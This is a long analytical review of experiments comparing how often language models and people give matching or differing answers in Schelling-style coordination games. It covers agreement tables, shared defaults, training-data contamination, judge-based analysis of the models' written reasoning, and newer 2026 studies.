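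Ballestero and colleagues' main comparison fairly answers the question about two firms. If two recruiters would have read different documents and two copies of a model read the same ones, it doesn't matter to the firms that each recruiter would tend to choose the same documents again. But the comparison assumes that both copies receive the same prompt. Real firms would write their own instructions and attach their own files, and the agreement rate between runs of two different prompts can't exceed the average of the rates at which each prompt's runs agree with each other. Identical prompts therefore tend to overstate how alike two deployed copies would be. A researcher could check this by having several people write a prompt for the same task and comparing runs across prompts.

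When people choose their own models, some pairs will use the same one. Suppose three models have 50%, 30% and 20% of users. Two randomly chosen users will then have the same model 38% of the time. If self-agreement is 0.70 for every model and cross-model agreement is 0.50 for every pair, the overall rate is 0.38 × 0.70 + 0.62 × 0.50, or about 0.58. Averaging only over pairs with different models would give 0.50, and averaging only over pairs with the same model would give 0.70.

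A simple average over the sixteen models in the 2025 experiment does not estimate the market, because it gives a small open model as much weight as a popular commercial one. It also includes closely related models, such as three DeepSeek models based on Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and a different list could produce a different average. This is less of a problem for the 301 people, who were chosen from one large pool.

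Some researchers want to use models in place of human participants. For that purpose, running one prompt 100 times is like interviewing one person 100 times, so the answers may well vary less than those of 100 people. A fairer test is to describe a different person in each prompt. Ballestero and colleagues tried this with 50 profiles based on their participants' age, gender, occupation, education, and race or ethnicity. These profiles still leave out most of what makes people's answers differ, such as where they have lived or which sports they follow.

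A high agreement rate within each group can be misleading about how often mixed teams would match. When the 2025 participants tried to match on a car manufacturer, 47% wrote Ford and 23% wrote Toyota. Across the sixteen models, 98% of the answers were Toyota. At these rates, two people would match about 30% of the time and two model runs about 96%, but a person and a model would match only about 23% of the time. The people were trying to match other people and the models other models, so either group might have answered differently if they had expected to be paired with the other. Testing that requires an experiment in which people and models are told that they are playing each other.

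### Money, instructions and sessions

People played for real money, but the stakes were small. Only one question out of twelve decided the bonus, so a success on any given question was worth about 8 cents on average. If that was too little to make people think, they would have answered much as they would with no payoff. They would then have agreed less in the matching game, and more in the differing game, than they would have with higher stakes. This would exaggerate the models' advantage at matching and hide part of their disadvantage at differing.

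Participants in the differing arm seem to have made an effort, since their sessions averaged 4.9 minutes, compared with 3.9 in the picking arm and 3.8 in the matching arm. The short matching sessions may mean that people hardly deliberated when trying to match, or that obvious answers come to mind quickly. A researcher cannot pay a model, but can vary what people earn. If people agreed equally often with no bonus, a $1 bonus and a $10 bonus, money would not explain the gap between people and models.

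The wording also differed. The models were asked to think thoroughly, while people instead saw a reminder of their goal next to each question. Each addition may have helped the group that received it, so the net effect is unclear. Giving both groups the same text would remove this uncertainty.

People answered twelve questions in a row, which no model run did, and this may also have affected their choices. Someone who writes "Paris" and then "rose" may settle into a rule such as "give the most famous example", and such practice should help in both games. It would make the models' lead at matching look smaller than it is and their deficit at differing look larger. Boredom would have the opposite effect, since a bored participant may type whatever comes to mind.

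Because the questions were asked in random order, researchers can check for such effects. In an arm of about 100 people, roughly 25 saw any given topic among their first three questions, which gives about 300 pairs. Researchers could compare agreement within this group with agreement within the roughly 25 people who saw the topic among their last three. They could also easily ask a model all twelve questions in one conversation, in random order, and see whether its agreement changes.

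### Culture and timing

People who live in the same country share brands, celebrities and news, which should help them match. Ballestero and colleagues drew their sample from one country because culture may be crucial for coordination, citing a human experiment by Jackson and Xing (2014), *Culture-Dependent Strategies in Coordination Games*.

The human participants' answers clearly lean toward American places and people. When trying to match, half of the participants named New York as their city, while the models' most common answer was Paris. The participants' five most common athletes were Michael Jordan, LeBron James, Tom Brady, Travis Kelce and Kobe Bryant, all American. The models' second and third most common were the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo.

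For a question about people in general, the 2025 sample probably understates the models' advantage at matching, because a worldwide sample would probably have matched less often. The effect on differing should be small, because people from one country already match only about 4% of the time when they try to differ. For a question about American workplaces, an American sample is the right one. Researchers can measure the effect of culture by recruiting in several countries, asking everyone the same questions, and comparing same-country pairs with mixed pairs. Participants should also know where their partner lives, since an American who expects to be paired with a Brazilian may not write Ford.

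The human participants also shared a date, since all of them took part on November 24. Only 11% named November when they just had to pick a month, but 36% did when they were trying to match, which made it the most popular answer. The current month is a sensible focal point for people who know that their partner is answering at about the same time. The models' prompts did not mention a date, and their most popular answer was January, with 51%. If the date helped people match, the models lacked a cue that the people had. Adding the date to the models' prompts would remove this difference, and repeating the human experiment in another month would show whether people's most popular answer changes with the month.

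### Old answers in the training data

The text used to train language models may include the experiments that researchers now use to test them. *The Strategy of Conflict* has been in print for decades, and many articles and textbooks retell its puzzles. A model that has read that people meet at Grand Central at noon can give that answer without working out what another player would do. Such recall would raise agreement on the classic questions, both between copies of one model and between different models, and make the models look better at matching than they would be on unfamiliar questions.

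The question asking for a positive number may be a case of this. In the 2025 experiment, 79% of the models' answers in the matching arm were 1, the number that Schelling's respondents favored and that he explained by logic. Among human participants, 33% wrote 2 and only 22% wrote 1. The models may have reasoned that 1 is the smallest positive number, or they may have learned from books that 1 is the right answer to this puzzle, and their choices are compatible with both explanations.

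The risk is greater when researchers reuse published questions along with the old human results, as Aharon and colleagues did with the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. People clearly outperformed the models on the Nottingham questions, which gives some reason to doubt that the models had simply memorized the answers. Models that all recalled the most popular human answer would have agreed almost perfectly. Partial recall could still have raised the models' scores on some questions.

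Human data can also go out of date, as the answers about New York did. An option that stood out to students in 2010 may be more or less prominent today, which could raise or lower the human rate. Asking people the same questions today would show how much the answers have changed.

New questions offer the best protection against recall. A researcher could write them after the models' training cutoff, collect answers from people and models in the same week, and keep the human answers private until the models have finished. The researcher could also include some classic questions of similar difficulty to estimate contamination. If people do equally well on both sets but the models match much more often on the classic questions, the models have probably seen the answers.

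Even a single question can be informative if people today answer it differently from the published results. For instance, a model that names Grand Central as a meeting place in New York may be drawing on the literature rather than on what would occur to a partner now.

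## How do models' agreement rates compare with people's?

Ballestero and colleagues found that language models agree more often than people do in all three arms. The models therefore did better than people at matching and worse at differing. The table shows the main results, averaged over the twelve topics.

| Who is paired | Picking | Matching | Differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
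| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| All pairs of the sixteen models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The last row seems to include pairs of a model and its own copy. Without those pairs, its values would be about 35%, 51% and 7%. The data are from November 2025, so the models tested are now at least a year old.

### Habit and response to the payoff

In the picking arm, two copies of a model named the same thing about four times as often as two people did. Over 50 runs, a model gave about five different answers per topic on average, compared with about nineteen from 50 people.

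Agreement rose when the payoff rewarded matching and fell when it rewarded differing. This happened among people, among copies of the same model and across all pairs of models, so the models were not just repeating their usual answers.

Whether people or models respond more strongly to the payoff depends on the measure. When the payoff rewarded differing, copies of a model reduced their agreement rate by 31 percentage points, while people reduced theirs by only 10. But people started at 14%, so they eliminated about 70% of their agreement, compared with about half for copies. When the payoff rewarded matching, people's agreement rose by 17 points and copies' by 14, although copies had less room to improve. The players' payoff depends on the final rate, and when differing was rewarded, two copies still matched nearly seven times as often as two people.

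The size of the models' response also depends on the control. When Ballestero and colleagues added the games' request to think to the picking arm and reran it, self-agreement fell from 57% to 45% among the fourteen models they could still test. Compared with this closer control, the reward for matching raises agreement by about 28 points instead of 16, and the reward for differing lowers it by about 19 points instead of 31. More than a third of the apparent response to the differing rule may therefore come from the request to think, while the main table understates the response to the matching rule.

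Replacing copies of one model with a mix of models lowers agreement by about 20 points in every arm. In the matching game, the mix's agreement rate is still 21 points above people's. In the differing game, the gap with people shrinks from 23 points to 4, so most of the models' difficulty with differing arises when they face copies of themselves.

### Differences between models

The averages hide large differences. This table lists how often each model agreed with itself, starting with the best at differing.

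| Model | Reasoning model | Picking | Matching | Differing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | Yes | 28% | 40% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 37% | 65% | 12% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 57% | 77% | 14% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | Yes | 35% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek Llama 70B | Yes | 37% | 74% | 21% |
| Qwen3 14B | Yes | 45% | 70% | 23% |
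| Phi-4-reasoning | Yes | 59% | 74% | 24% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 71% | 66% | 28% |
| Phi-4 | No | 69% | 65% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 68% | 81% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | No | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 66% | 75% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| *People* | | 14% | 31% | 4% |

In every arm, every model agreed with itself more often than people agreed with one another. Even DeepSeek-R1, which was the best at differing, matched its copy almost three times as often as two people matched each other.

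The ten reasoning models take the top ten places. In the differing arm they average 17% agreement, while the other six average 44%, or 34% without Gemma. In the matching arm, both groups average between 70% and 76%. Temperature does not explain the gap in the differing arm, since a larger share of the reasoning models ran at the lower setting, which should have raised their agreement. But the two groups differ in other ways, such as size and maker. Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning, closely related Microsoft models that ran at the same temperature, are only four points apart.

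Gemma 3 27B's agreement rate hardly changed. Two copies of it trying to differ would have won only 7% of the time, whereas flipping a coin between two answers would have won half the time. Gemma also wrote only 119 sentences of reasoning across its 600 runs in the differing arm. Without Gemma, the models' average agreement rate in that arm would be 23% instead of 27%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the widest gap between the two games, at 73 points. It matched its copy 85% of the time when matching was rewarded and 12% when differing was rewarded. DeepSeek Llama 8B did equally well at differing because its answers were already scattered, with only 28% agreement when picking. It was also the worst of the sixteen models at matching.

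Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement fell by 63 points when the payoff rewarded differing, the largest fall of any model, but it also fell by 10 points when the payoff rewarded matching. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 had smaller drops in the matching arm. The request to think may explain these drops. Claude 4 Sonnet showed no reasoning when picking and about seven sentences per run when matching, and two runs that reason at length have more chances to reach different answers. Comparing the matching results with those from the picking prompt that asks for thought would show whether the matching rule itself lowered agreement.

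A model can also give many different answers and still repeat the same ones across runs. In the differing arm, o4-mini gave about 24 different answers per topic in 50 runs, and DeepSeek-R1 gave 19. But o4-mini had the higher self-agreement because it repeated a few answers more often.

#### Does habit predict performance?

Ballestero and colleagues compared every pair of models, including each model with its copy, and found that pairs that agree more often when picking also tend to agree more often in both games. Frequent agreement when picking therefore tends to help a pair in the matching game and hurt it in the differing game.

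For the self-agreement rates in the table above, the correlation with picking is 0.67 in the matching arm and 0.60 in the differing arm. Without Gemma, which is an extreme case, the correlations fall to 0.58 and 0.42, and 0.42 is weak evidence with only fifteen models. There are also clear exceptions, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, which had much stronger habits than GPT-4o but was better at differing.

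### Favorite answers

The most common answers show what lies behind these rates. The percentages for models pool all sixteen.

| Topic | People: picking | People: matching | People: differing | Models: picking | Models: matching | Models: differing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Rose 49% | Rose 84% | Rose 10% | Rose 71% | Rose 95% | Sunflower 10% |
| Food | Pizza 24% | Pizza 43% | Pizza 7% | Pizza 53% | Pizza 74% | Sushi 14% |
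| Shape | Triangle 33% | Square 49% | Triangle 16% | Triangle 38% | Circle 63% | Pentagon 20% |
| Month | April 12% | November 36% | February 17% | January 23% | January 51% | September 30% |
| Positive number | 2 (20%) | 2 (33%) | 8 (12%) | 7 (37%) | 1 (79%) | 7 (15%) |
| Character trait | Honesty 18% | Honesty 32% | Honesty 20% | Empathy 28% | Honesty 57% | Empathy 20% |

Sometimes the matching payoff made an existing favorite more popular, as with roses and pizza. In other cases the favorite changed. For example, models moved from 7 to 1 when choosing numbers, and people moved from triangles to squares when choosing shapes. Whether such a switch is evidence of strategy is a separate question from how often players match.

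When rewarded for differing, both groups mostly moved away from their favorite answers, but people trying to differ answered "honesty" slightly more often than people just picking. Models often moved to the same less obvious answer. For example, almost a third of their answers about months were September.

We can also use these shares to estimate how often two random people, or two random runs from the mix of models, would match on a topic. For letters of the alphabet, 73% of people trying to match chose A, while the models split between E (50%) and A (46%). Two people would match about 53% of the time and two runs from the mix about 46%. For diseases, about half of people named cancer, while the models spread their answers over influenza, diabetes, cancer, COVID-19 and Alzheimer's, so the estimated rates are 28% for people and 20% for the mix. Models therefore don't match more often than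 people on every topic when different models have to match one another. A single model may still match its own copy more often than two people match each other.

For months in the differing arm, the same calculation gives 9% or 10% for people and about 16% for the mix of models. The rate for people is close to the 8.3% expected from uniform random choice.

### A mixed result on closed lists

Aharon and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent advantage for models on the multiple-choice questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham. The table gives the normalized index, on which uniform random choice scores about 1. It pools three Llama models in one column and two Qwen models in the other.

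| Questions | Task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guessing | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Matching | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guessing | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Matching | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When picking, people agreed barely more than chance, and the models agreed much more. The gap shrank when the task was to match, because people improved much more than the models did. On the Nottingham questions, people's agreement rose by 0.98, compared with 0.29 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen. But in the experiment with open-ended questions, copies of a model led people by 44 points when picking and 41 when matching.

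Aharon and colleagues base their main conclusion on a larger pool of models, made up of the five in the table and two of OpenAI's open GPT-oss models. This pool did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse at both guessing and matching on the Nottingham ones. They write that people do better on Nottingham even when the models all come from a single family. The table does not support this for Llama, which does better than people, or for Qwen, which does about as well as people at matching and better at guessing.

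#### Culture and centrality

Aharon and colleagues explain the Nottingham losses by arguing that people choose options that stand out through shared cultural knowledge, while models favor structurally central options, such as the midpoint of a range. To test this, they compared people's choices with those of GPT-oss-120B, using GPT-5.2 to label what makes each option stand out. On the Nottingham questions, GPT-oss-120B's choices clustered on central options, while people's choices reflected a wider range of features. On the Amsterdam questions, the model's choices were spread more evenly.

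Some questions fit the cultural half of this account well. Given five times of the week, people who were guessing or trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two options. Given four US states and Ontario, people favored Florida, a famous vacation spot. The models tended to choose whichever option came first in the list.

The models' largest failure came on a question with five prizes: champagne, chocolate, money, nothing and a trophy. People trying to match chose money and scored 4.33 out of a possible 5. Models trying to match most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. They scored 2.80 when simply picking, so the instruction to match did not help them. People scored only 1.46 when simply picking, because some preferred other prizes.

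The evidence that models favor central options is weaker. It comes from one model's choices and another model's labels, and several of the failures seem to have other explanations. Choosing the first option in a shuffled list is position bias, and chocolate is not obviously central. When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, although 1980 is the middle year. Models may tend to choose central options, but these examples suggest that they used several kinds of cue that people did not share.

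#### Why the two studies differ

Part of the difference in results comes from which models are paired. In a pool of seven models with equal numbers of runs, only about one pair in seven consists of two runs of the same model. The pooled result is therefore closer to the first study's 52% for all pairs than to its 72% for two runs of the same model. Pooling makes a large difference on the Nottingham questions, where the seven models agree less often than people but the three Llama models agree more often. But mixed models still agree much more often than people on most open-ended questions, so pooling cannot be the whole explanation.

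The order of the options also varied between runs. If a model always chooses the first option, and each of the three orders puts a different option first, two runs will match only when they use the same order, which is true of about a third of pairs. With a fixed order, all of its runs would have matched. The open-ended questions did not have this source of disagreement.

The questions seem to have suited people better. All the Nottingham questions described above have five options, so people's score of 2.18 corresponds to an agreement rate of about 44%, compared with only 31% on open-ended questions. A short list rules out most unusual answers and can put an obvious candidate, such as money, in front of everybody. Models had less to gain because they already gave few different answers to open-ended questions. Llama's score of 2.50 corresponds to about 50%, below the 81% that Llama 3.3 70B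 achieved with its copy in the other study.

Finally, the human players in Nottingham shared a city and perhaps knowledge of local events, while the 2025 participants came from across the United States. The Nottingham players should find it easier to match on a question with a local or cultural cue.

The studies changed all of these factors at once, so how much each one contributes can't be determined. Running the same models and people on both sets of questions, with one fixed order of options, would separate the effect of the questions from that of the other factors. Reporting copies and mixed pairs separately would then show the effect of pooling them.

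### Models from 2026

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the three-arm experiment on the newest models. Aharon and colleagues ran supplementary tests on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their design has no arm that rewards differing.

The closest study to a replication covers only picking. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one example from each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, and ran each prompt eight times. The models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8, and most of the data date from September and October 2026. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

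Three topics allow a rough comparison with the 2025 picking results.

| Answer | People, 2025 | Sixteen models, 2025 | 105 models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose, as a flower | 49% | 71% | 92% |
| Blue, as a color | 44% | 78% | 81% |
| Toyota, as a car maker or brand | 23% | 92% | 94% |

The prompts differed because Parikh asked for one word only. Without that limit, the rate for rose fell to 85% and the rate for blue to 77%. The 2026 group also includes many older models. Even so, there is no sign that the shared habits of 2025 have disappeared. Parikh also compared the models with published data on what people name when asked for members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories.

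Newer models don't consistently give more similar answers. Parikh scores each model in bits by how unexpected its answers are, given the answers of all the other models. Each extra bit means the answers are half as likely. Google's scores fell from 2.11 bits for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, raising the probability of a typical answer from about 23% to about 46%. OpenAI's fell from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's also fell, reaching 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest score of any model, but rose again to 1.98 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Across all the models, Parikh found no clear trend with release order after controlling for model tier.

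A model can give unusual answers and still repeat them consistently. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" for a cheese and "mango" for a fruit in all eight runs, while most other models gave more common answers. Two copies of such a model would match each other almost every time but would rarely match a different model. A low conformity score therefore does not mean that copies of a model would be good at giving different answers from each other.

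The only evidence on how 2026 models would play these two games comes from related tasks with different rules. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on payoff tables. It found that copies of the same model tend to do well when they need to choose the same action but have trouble when they need to choose different ones, especially for several open models. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that copies collide when they have to divide targets among themselves over several steps.

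*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured self-agreement more directly, in a two-action game where the best strategy for one of the players is to choose each action half the time, so two copies in that role should agree 50% of the time. When they reasoned before answering, copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed in 90% to 97% of cases, depending on the payoffs, and copies of GPT-6 Luna in 95% to 97%. These copies were not playing each other and had no reward for differing, so the figures are not comparable with the 27% from 2025. But they show that some models from late 2026 still make the same choice nearly every time when they would do better to randomize.

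## Does a high match rate show that a model reasons about the other player?

A high match rate cannot by itself show that a model reasons about the other player, since players can also match out of habit. Skeptics think habit is enough to explain high match rates. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they pick up the same default answers and can match without considering the other player.

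### The case for shared defaults

The best evidence that models can match without reasoning about the other player comes from Parikh, whose prompts mention neither a partner nor a reward. When 105 models named a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak", so two randomly chosen answers would match about 90% of the time. In an older survey of American students, only 31% named oak first.

Models often share a second choice too. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were "mustard". When Parikh asked an earlier group of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian", and three fruits made up 84%. Changing the wording of a prompt can therefore produce a new shared default. Asking models to match also changes the wording, so a skeptic can argue that they simply give the answers they associate with that kind of prompt.

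These defaults seem to come largely from the original training text. Parikh also examined open models that had only learned to continue text and had not yet been trained as assistants. Among about six popular answers per category, these models ranked the overall favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

### An informal test of five models

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an experiment posted on an online forum, shows how hard it is to tell from matches alone whether a model reasons about the other players. Its author gave 75 short prompts, such as "An island" and "A surprising word", to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer, up to 4 points per prompt. GPT-5 averaged the most points per prompt, at 1.84, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the fewest, at 1.64. Overall, two different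 models matched 43% of the time.

All five models answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Their answers to other prompts differed. For "A rich man", the answers included "A poor man", "If I were a Rich Man" and "nothing". When asked for an AI model, Grok 4 answered "Grok", which was unlikely to match the other four models' answers.

The experiment had no control condition in which the models answered the same prompts without a reward for matching. In the picking arm of Ballestero and colleagues, 7 was already the models' most common choice of positive number, so they could easily agree on it without considering a partner. Odd prompts can also have a shared default, as the unusual fruits showed. This could explain "pond", a stranger answer that the post's author was impressed to see from all five models.

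One commenter objected that the results looked like "shared bias, not mutual reasoning", and that nobody could tell the two apart with this design. The author replied by quoting Claude's written reasoning about "An island", in which Claude calls the task a coordination game and looks for a "schelling point" answer, a term the instructions never used. The author also agreed that it would be interesting to run the prompts without the scoring rule, as a baseline.

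The passage shows that Claude recognized what kind of problem it faced, but not that this helped it match anyone. "An island" was one of the prompts where the author expected full agreement and didn't get it.

### Agreement rises when matching pays

The experiment by Ballestero and colleagues includes the missing control, a picking arm. Agreement was higher in the matching arm than in the picking arm, by 14 percentage points when a model was paired with a copy of itself and by 16 points across all pairs, so the models did not simply give their usual answers.

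Agreement fell when the researchers added the matching prompt's request for careful thought to the picking prompt, so that request does not explain the rise in agreement under the matching prompt.

In other settings, reasoning can have the opposite effect and make answers more typical. Parikh tested 25 models whose reasoning mode users can switch off, and 22 gave more typical answers with it on. On average, an answer given with reasoning on was about one and a half times as common among the other models as one given with it off. A researcher who compared a non-reasoning model that was only asked to pick an answer against a reasoning model that was trying to match could mistake this effect for strategy.

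Even with a good control, agreement might rise because the matching rule leads a model to consider its partner, or just because the rule makes the model give its most common answer more often. Looking at which answers the model gives helps to distinguish these explanations.

### When the favorite answer changes

For two of the twelve topics, the matching rule completely changed which answers were popular. The table pools the responses of all sixteen models.

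| Topic | Answer | Picking | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive number | 7 | 37% | 14% |
| Positive number | 42 | 33% | 5% |
| Positive number | 5 | 12% | 2% |
| Positive number | 1 | 5.8% | 78.8% |
| Letter | A | 27% | 46% |
| Letter | M | 16% | 4% |
| Letter | E | 8% | 50.1% |

The number 1 rose from fourth place to first, and the letter E from fifth to first. Ballestero and colleagues treat these changes as signs of Schelling salience. Both choices are easy to single out because 1 is the smallest positive integer and E is the most common letter in English text.

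A change in the most common answer is stronger evidence than a rise in that answer's share, because a model can't change its most common answer just by becoming less random. If a model picks numbers with the shares in the table, halving its temperature would square those shares and rescale them. The share for 7 would rise to about 52% and the share for 42 to about 41%, while the share for 1 would fall to about 1%. Lowering the temperature makes the leading answers more common but never changes their order. The share for 1 rose from 5.8% to 78.8%, so the matching prompt must have given the models a different reason to choose it.

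The result for roses is less informative. Roses were already the most common choice of flower and became more common, as we would expect if models considered their partner, but also if their answers became more consistent for some other reason.

The most common answer changed on six of the twelve topics: cities, diseases, shapes, letters, numbers and character traits. Ballestero and colleagues also found that individual models' favorites changed in many cases, so the pooled figures do not just reflect a different balance between models. But their table of favorites uses the original picking prompt, which did not ask models to think, so that request may have caused some of the changes. Publishing the favorites from the picking arm that included the request would show whether it did.

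A skeptic can still argue that models recognize the puzzle and recall 1 as its standard answer, without working out what their partner will do. A person who has read Schelling may do the same.

Changing the answer does not always help models match either. On letters, the models split almost evenly between E and A. On athletes, the matching rule seems to have made matches less likely. LeBron James's share of the answers fell from 68% in the picking arm to 37% in the matching arm, while Lionel Messi's rose from 14% to 34%. Based on these shares, the chance that two responses from the mix of models match fell from about 49% to 29%. Some models may have reasoned that a footballer is better known worldwide, but they failed to predict that many others would stay with James.

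### What the models write before they answer

Researchers can also look for thoughts about a partner in the models' written reasoning. The models write much more when matching pays. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 11 sentences per run when picking, 17 when the picking prompt also asked it to think, and 68 when trying to match. Ballestero and colleagues analyzed the content of this reasoning in two ways.

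#### Comparing sentences

The first analysis measures how close each sentence is in meaning to a set of examples:

1. Split the reasoning into sentences, and keep those that contain a word related to being obvious, obscure or random. This left 227,907 sentences.
2. Use an OpenAI model to turn each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
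3. Write six example sentences for each of six attitudes: choosing or avoiding obvious answers, choosing or avoiding obscure answers, and choosing or avoiding random answers. Average the six embeddings for each attitude.
4. Assign every sentence to the attitude whose average is closest to it.

Counting words alone would misclassify a sentence like "Paris is too obvious", in which the model is avoiding the obvious answer. The vast majority of sentences in the picking arm favored obvious answers, and the share was even higher in the matching arm. In the differing arm, most sentences were about obscure answers.

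This fits the incentives, but it is weak evidence about whether models consider a partner. The examples for choosing an obvious answer include both "I should choose the most popular alternative" and a sentence about what others are likely to choose, so the method groups a model's own default with its prediction of someone else's choice. Models that write more also count for more. Phi-4-reasoning wrote 37% of the reasoning sentences in the matching arm, and GPT-4o contributed no sentences to the analysis.

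#### Using a model as a judge

For the second analysis, Gemini 2.5 Flash read each text as a whole and chose the category that best described its main reasoning. It knew the topic and the general design of the experiment, but Ballestero and colleagues did not tell it which arm or model the text came from. It had eight categories to choose from:

| Category | Reason for the answer |
|---|---|
| Primary salience | It was the first or most obvious answer to come to mind |
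| Secondary salience | It will probably come to the other player's mind |
| Higher-order salience | The other player will probably expect me to find it obvious |
| Schelling salience | It stands out to anyone trying to solve a matching problem |
| Obscurity | It is rare, so the other player is unlikely to choose it |
| Higher-order obscurity | It is uncommon, but not an obvious choice for someone looking for a rare answer |
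| Randomization | The model chose at random, for example from a list |
| Not mentioned | The text gives no reason, or none of the above |

The most common categories were "not mentioned" and primary salience in the picking arm, secondary salience and Schelling salience in the matching arm, and the two kinds of obscurity in the differing arm. Including the request to think in the picking prompt made little difference to these results.

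Secondary salience is the most direct evidence against the skeptics, since the model must write about what the other player will think of. Schelling salience is weaker evidence, because a model can look for a distinctive answer without predicting anything about its particular partner.

The written reasoning changed much more than the agreement between copies did. Compared with the picking arm, the share of texts with strategic reasoning rose by 68 percentage points in both the matching and differing arms, while agreement rose by 14 points in the matching arm and fell by 31 in the differing arm.

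This doesn't necessarily mean that the models ignored their reasoning. If a model always picks a rose and then reasons that its partner will also think of a rose, its reasoning has changed but its agreement rate can't rise. Copies already agreed 58% of the time when picking, so agreement could rise by at most 42 points, not 68. In the differing arm, agreement could have fallen by nearly 58 points, so more of that gap reflects a failure to turn the right strategy into different answers.

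#### What written reasoning can prove

Written reasoning shows which considerations a model can produce, but it does not prove that they determined the answer, since the model may settle on Paris first and then write a justification. A researcher could test this by editing the reasoning, for example by changing "Paris" to "Rome" in "the other player will think of Paris", and checking whether the answer changes. Ballestero and colleagues cite earlier work that found a causal link between models' written thoughts and their actions, but in a different setting.

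The judge may also misclassify texts. It can usually infer the arm from the text, because a model that is trying to match tends to mention the other player, and it might then choose the category that fits the game rather than the argument. Having people classify a sample of the texts, with direct references to the payoff removed, would show how often this happens. The judge must also choose a single category, even for a long text that considers several strategies.

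Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini provide only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit a passing thought about the partner or make a messy argument look more deliberate. GPT-4o wrote no reasoning in the matching arm, yet its self-agreement was 20 points higher there than when picking. A model can respond to the matching rule without writing about it, so missing text is not evidence that the model ignored its partner.

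### A game in which no convention is obvious

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a game in which good reasoning about a partner should lead to caution. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

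The rules don't specify whether "on" means cat or dog, so the light works only if both players give it the same meaning. If the chance of that is p and Bob always guesses, the expected score is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points if Bob reports what he sees. Alice should therefore use the light only if she is more than 75% sure that Bob will read it as she intends.

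In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, used the light with "on" meaning cat, even though it wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the "natural convention" and guessed wrong. Such failures were common, and pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5 points.

Both models wrote about their partner, so they did not simply ignore the other player, but they had no good reason to be confident in the partner's interpretation. Hayler and colleagues note that their experiments do not separate weak reasoning about a partner from a failure to recognize that no shared convention exists. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy, which was to remove the wall as Alice and, as Bob, to end the game if they saw only the light.

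### Does more reasoning improve matching?

If models match by working out what their partner will do, more reasoning might help them. Aharon and colleagues tested this with GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort. They expected higher effort to improve matching because earlier research suggests that people match better when they reason more about the task.

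More effort did not reliably improve matching on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, and sometimes reduced it. GPT-oss-120B often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in the list. Effort also made little difference in a bargaining game where two players separately decide who should get each of several disks and lose points when they disagree. The two models averaged 28.2 points at low effort and 29.0 at high.

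Some failures came from reasoning too elaborately about the partner. In one version of the Nottingham questions, the models were told that they and their partner were from Nottingham. Asked to choose a year, GPT-oss-120B at high effort often chose 1978, because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. It also chose red from a list of colors because red is the club's color. These answers take the partner's background into account, but a player who reasoned less elaborately might choose 2000 because it stands out from the other years.

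The results on newer models are mixed. In the game with the cat and the dog, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast did worse at higher reasoning effort and more often assumed a convention that did not exist. But Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often at higher effort. Hayler and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2, so newer models aren't always more cautious.

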